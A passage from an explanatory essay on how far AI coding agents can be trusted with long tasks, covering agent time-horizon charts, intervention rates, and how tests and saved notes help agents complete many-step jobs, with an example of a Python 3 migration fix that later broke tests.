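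In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a stronger argument from OpenAI's data. He says that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short period, and staff may give better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that a team can safely leave an agent alone on a job as long as its benchmark horizon.

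The intervention rate doesn't measure how much the agents depended on people, because a person who intervened may have redesigned the solution or only pointed out that it was wrong. In the Amazon study, telling the agent that its solution was wrong was enough to rescue some chains.

### How short lookahead can support long work

Frequent checks let an agent finish a long job without planning far ahead. Suppose a job takes 400 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Without checks, it finishes without an error 2% of the time. If a test after every 20 steps catches every error, and the agent can try each 20-step stretch up to three times, it succeeds 89% of the time. If the test misses half of the faulty stretches, the success rate drops to 12%.

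Notes save the agent from having to remember information or work it out again. If the conversation became too long during the shop's switch to cents, for example, the agent could start a new one from a saved list of the modules that still need changing. Restarting also removes the agent's earlier mistakes from its input, but any mistakes in the code remain, and only a test or a person can reveal them.

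These supports are missing when nobody has written a test for the behaviour that matters, when a failure takes weeks to appear, or when the reason for a decision was never written down. They are also weak for work such as designing a good evaluation, where no program can check whether the agent has succeeded.

Even a reliable test can't check code that hasn't been written yet. In another case from Pan and colleagues, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers had defined the old name once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the places its task involved. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. The developers' later code used `xrange` again, and eight of ten tests failed on the agent's version during an unrelated task about weekdays. The agent could hardly have predicted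 this, but a project note that `xrange` no longer worked might have prevented it.
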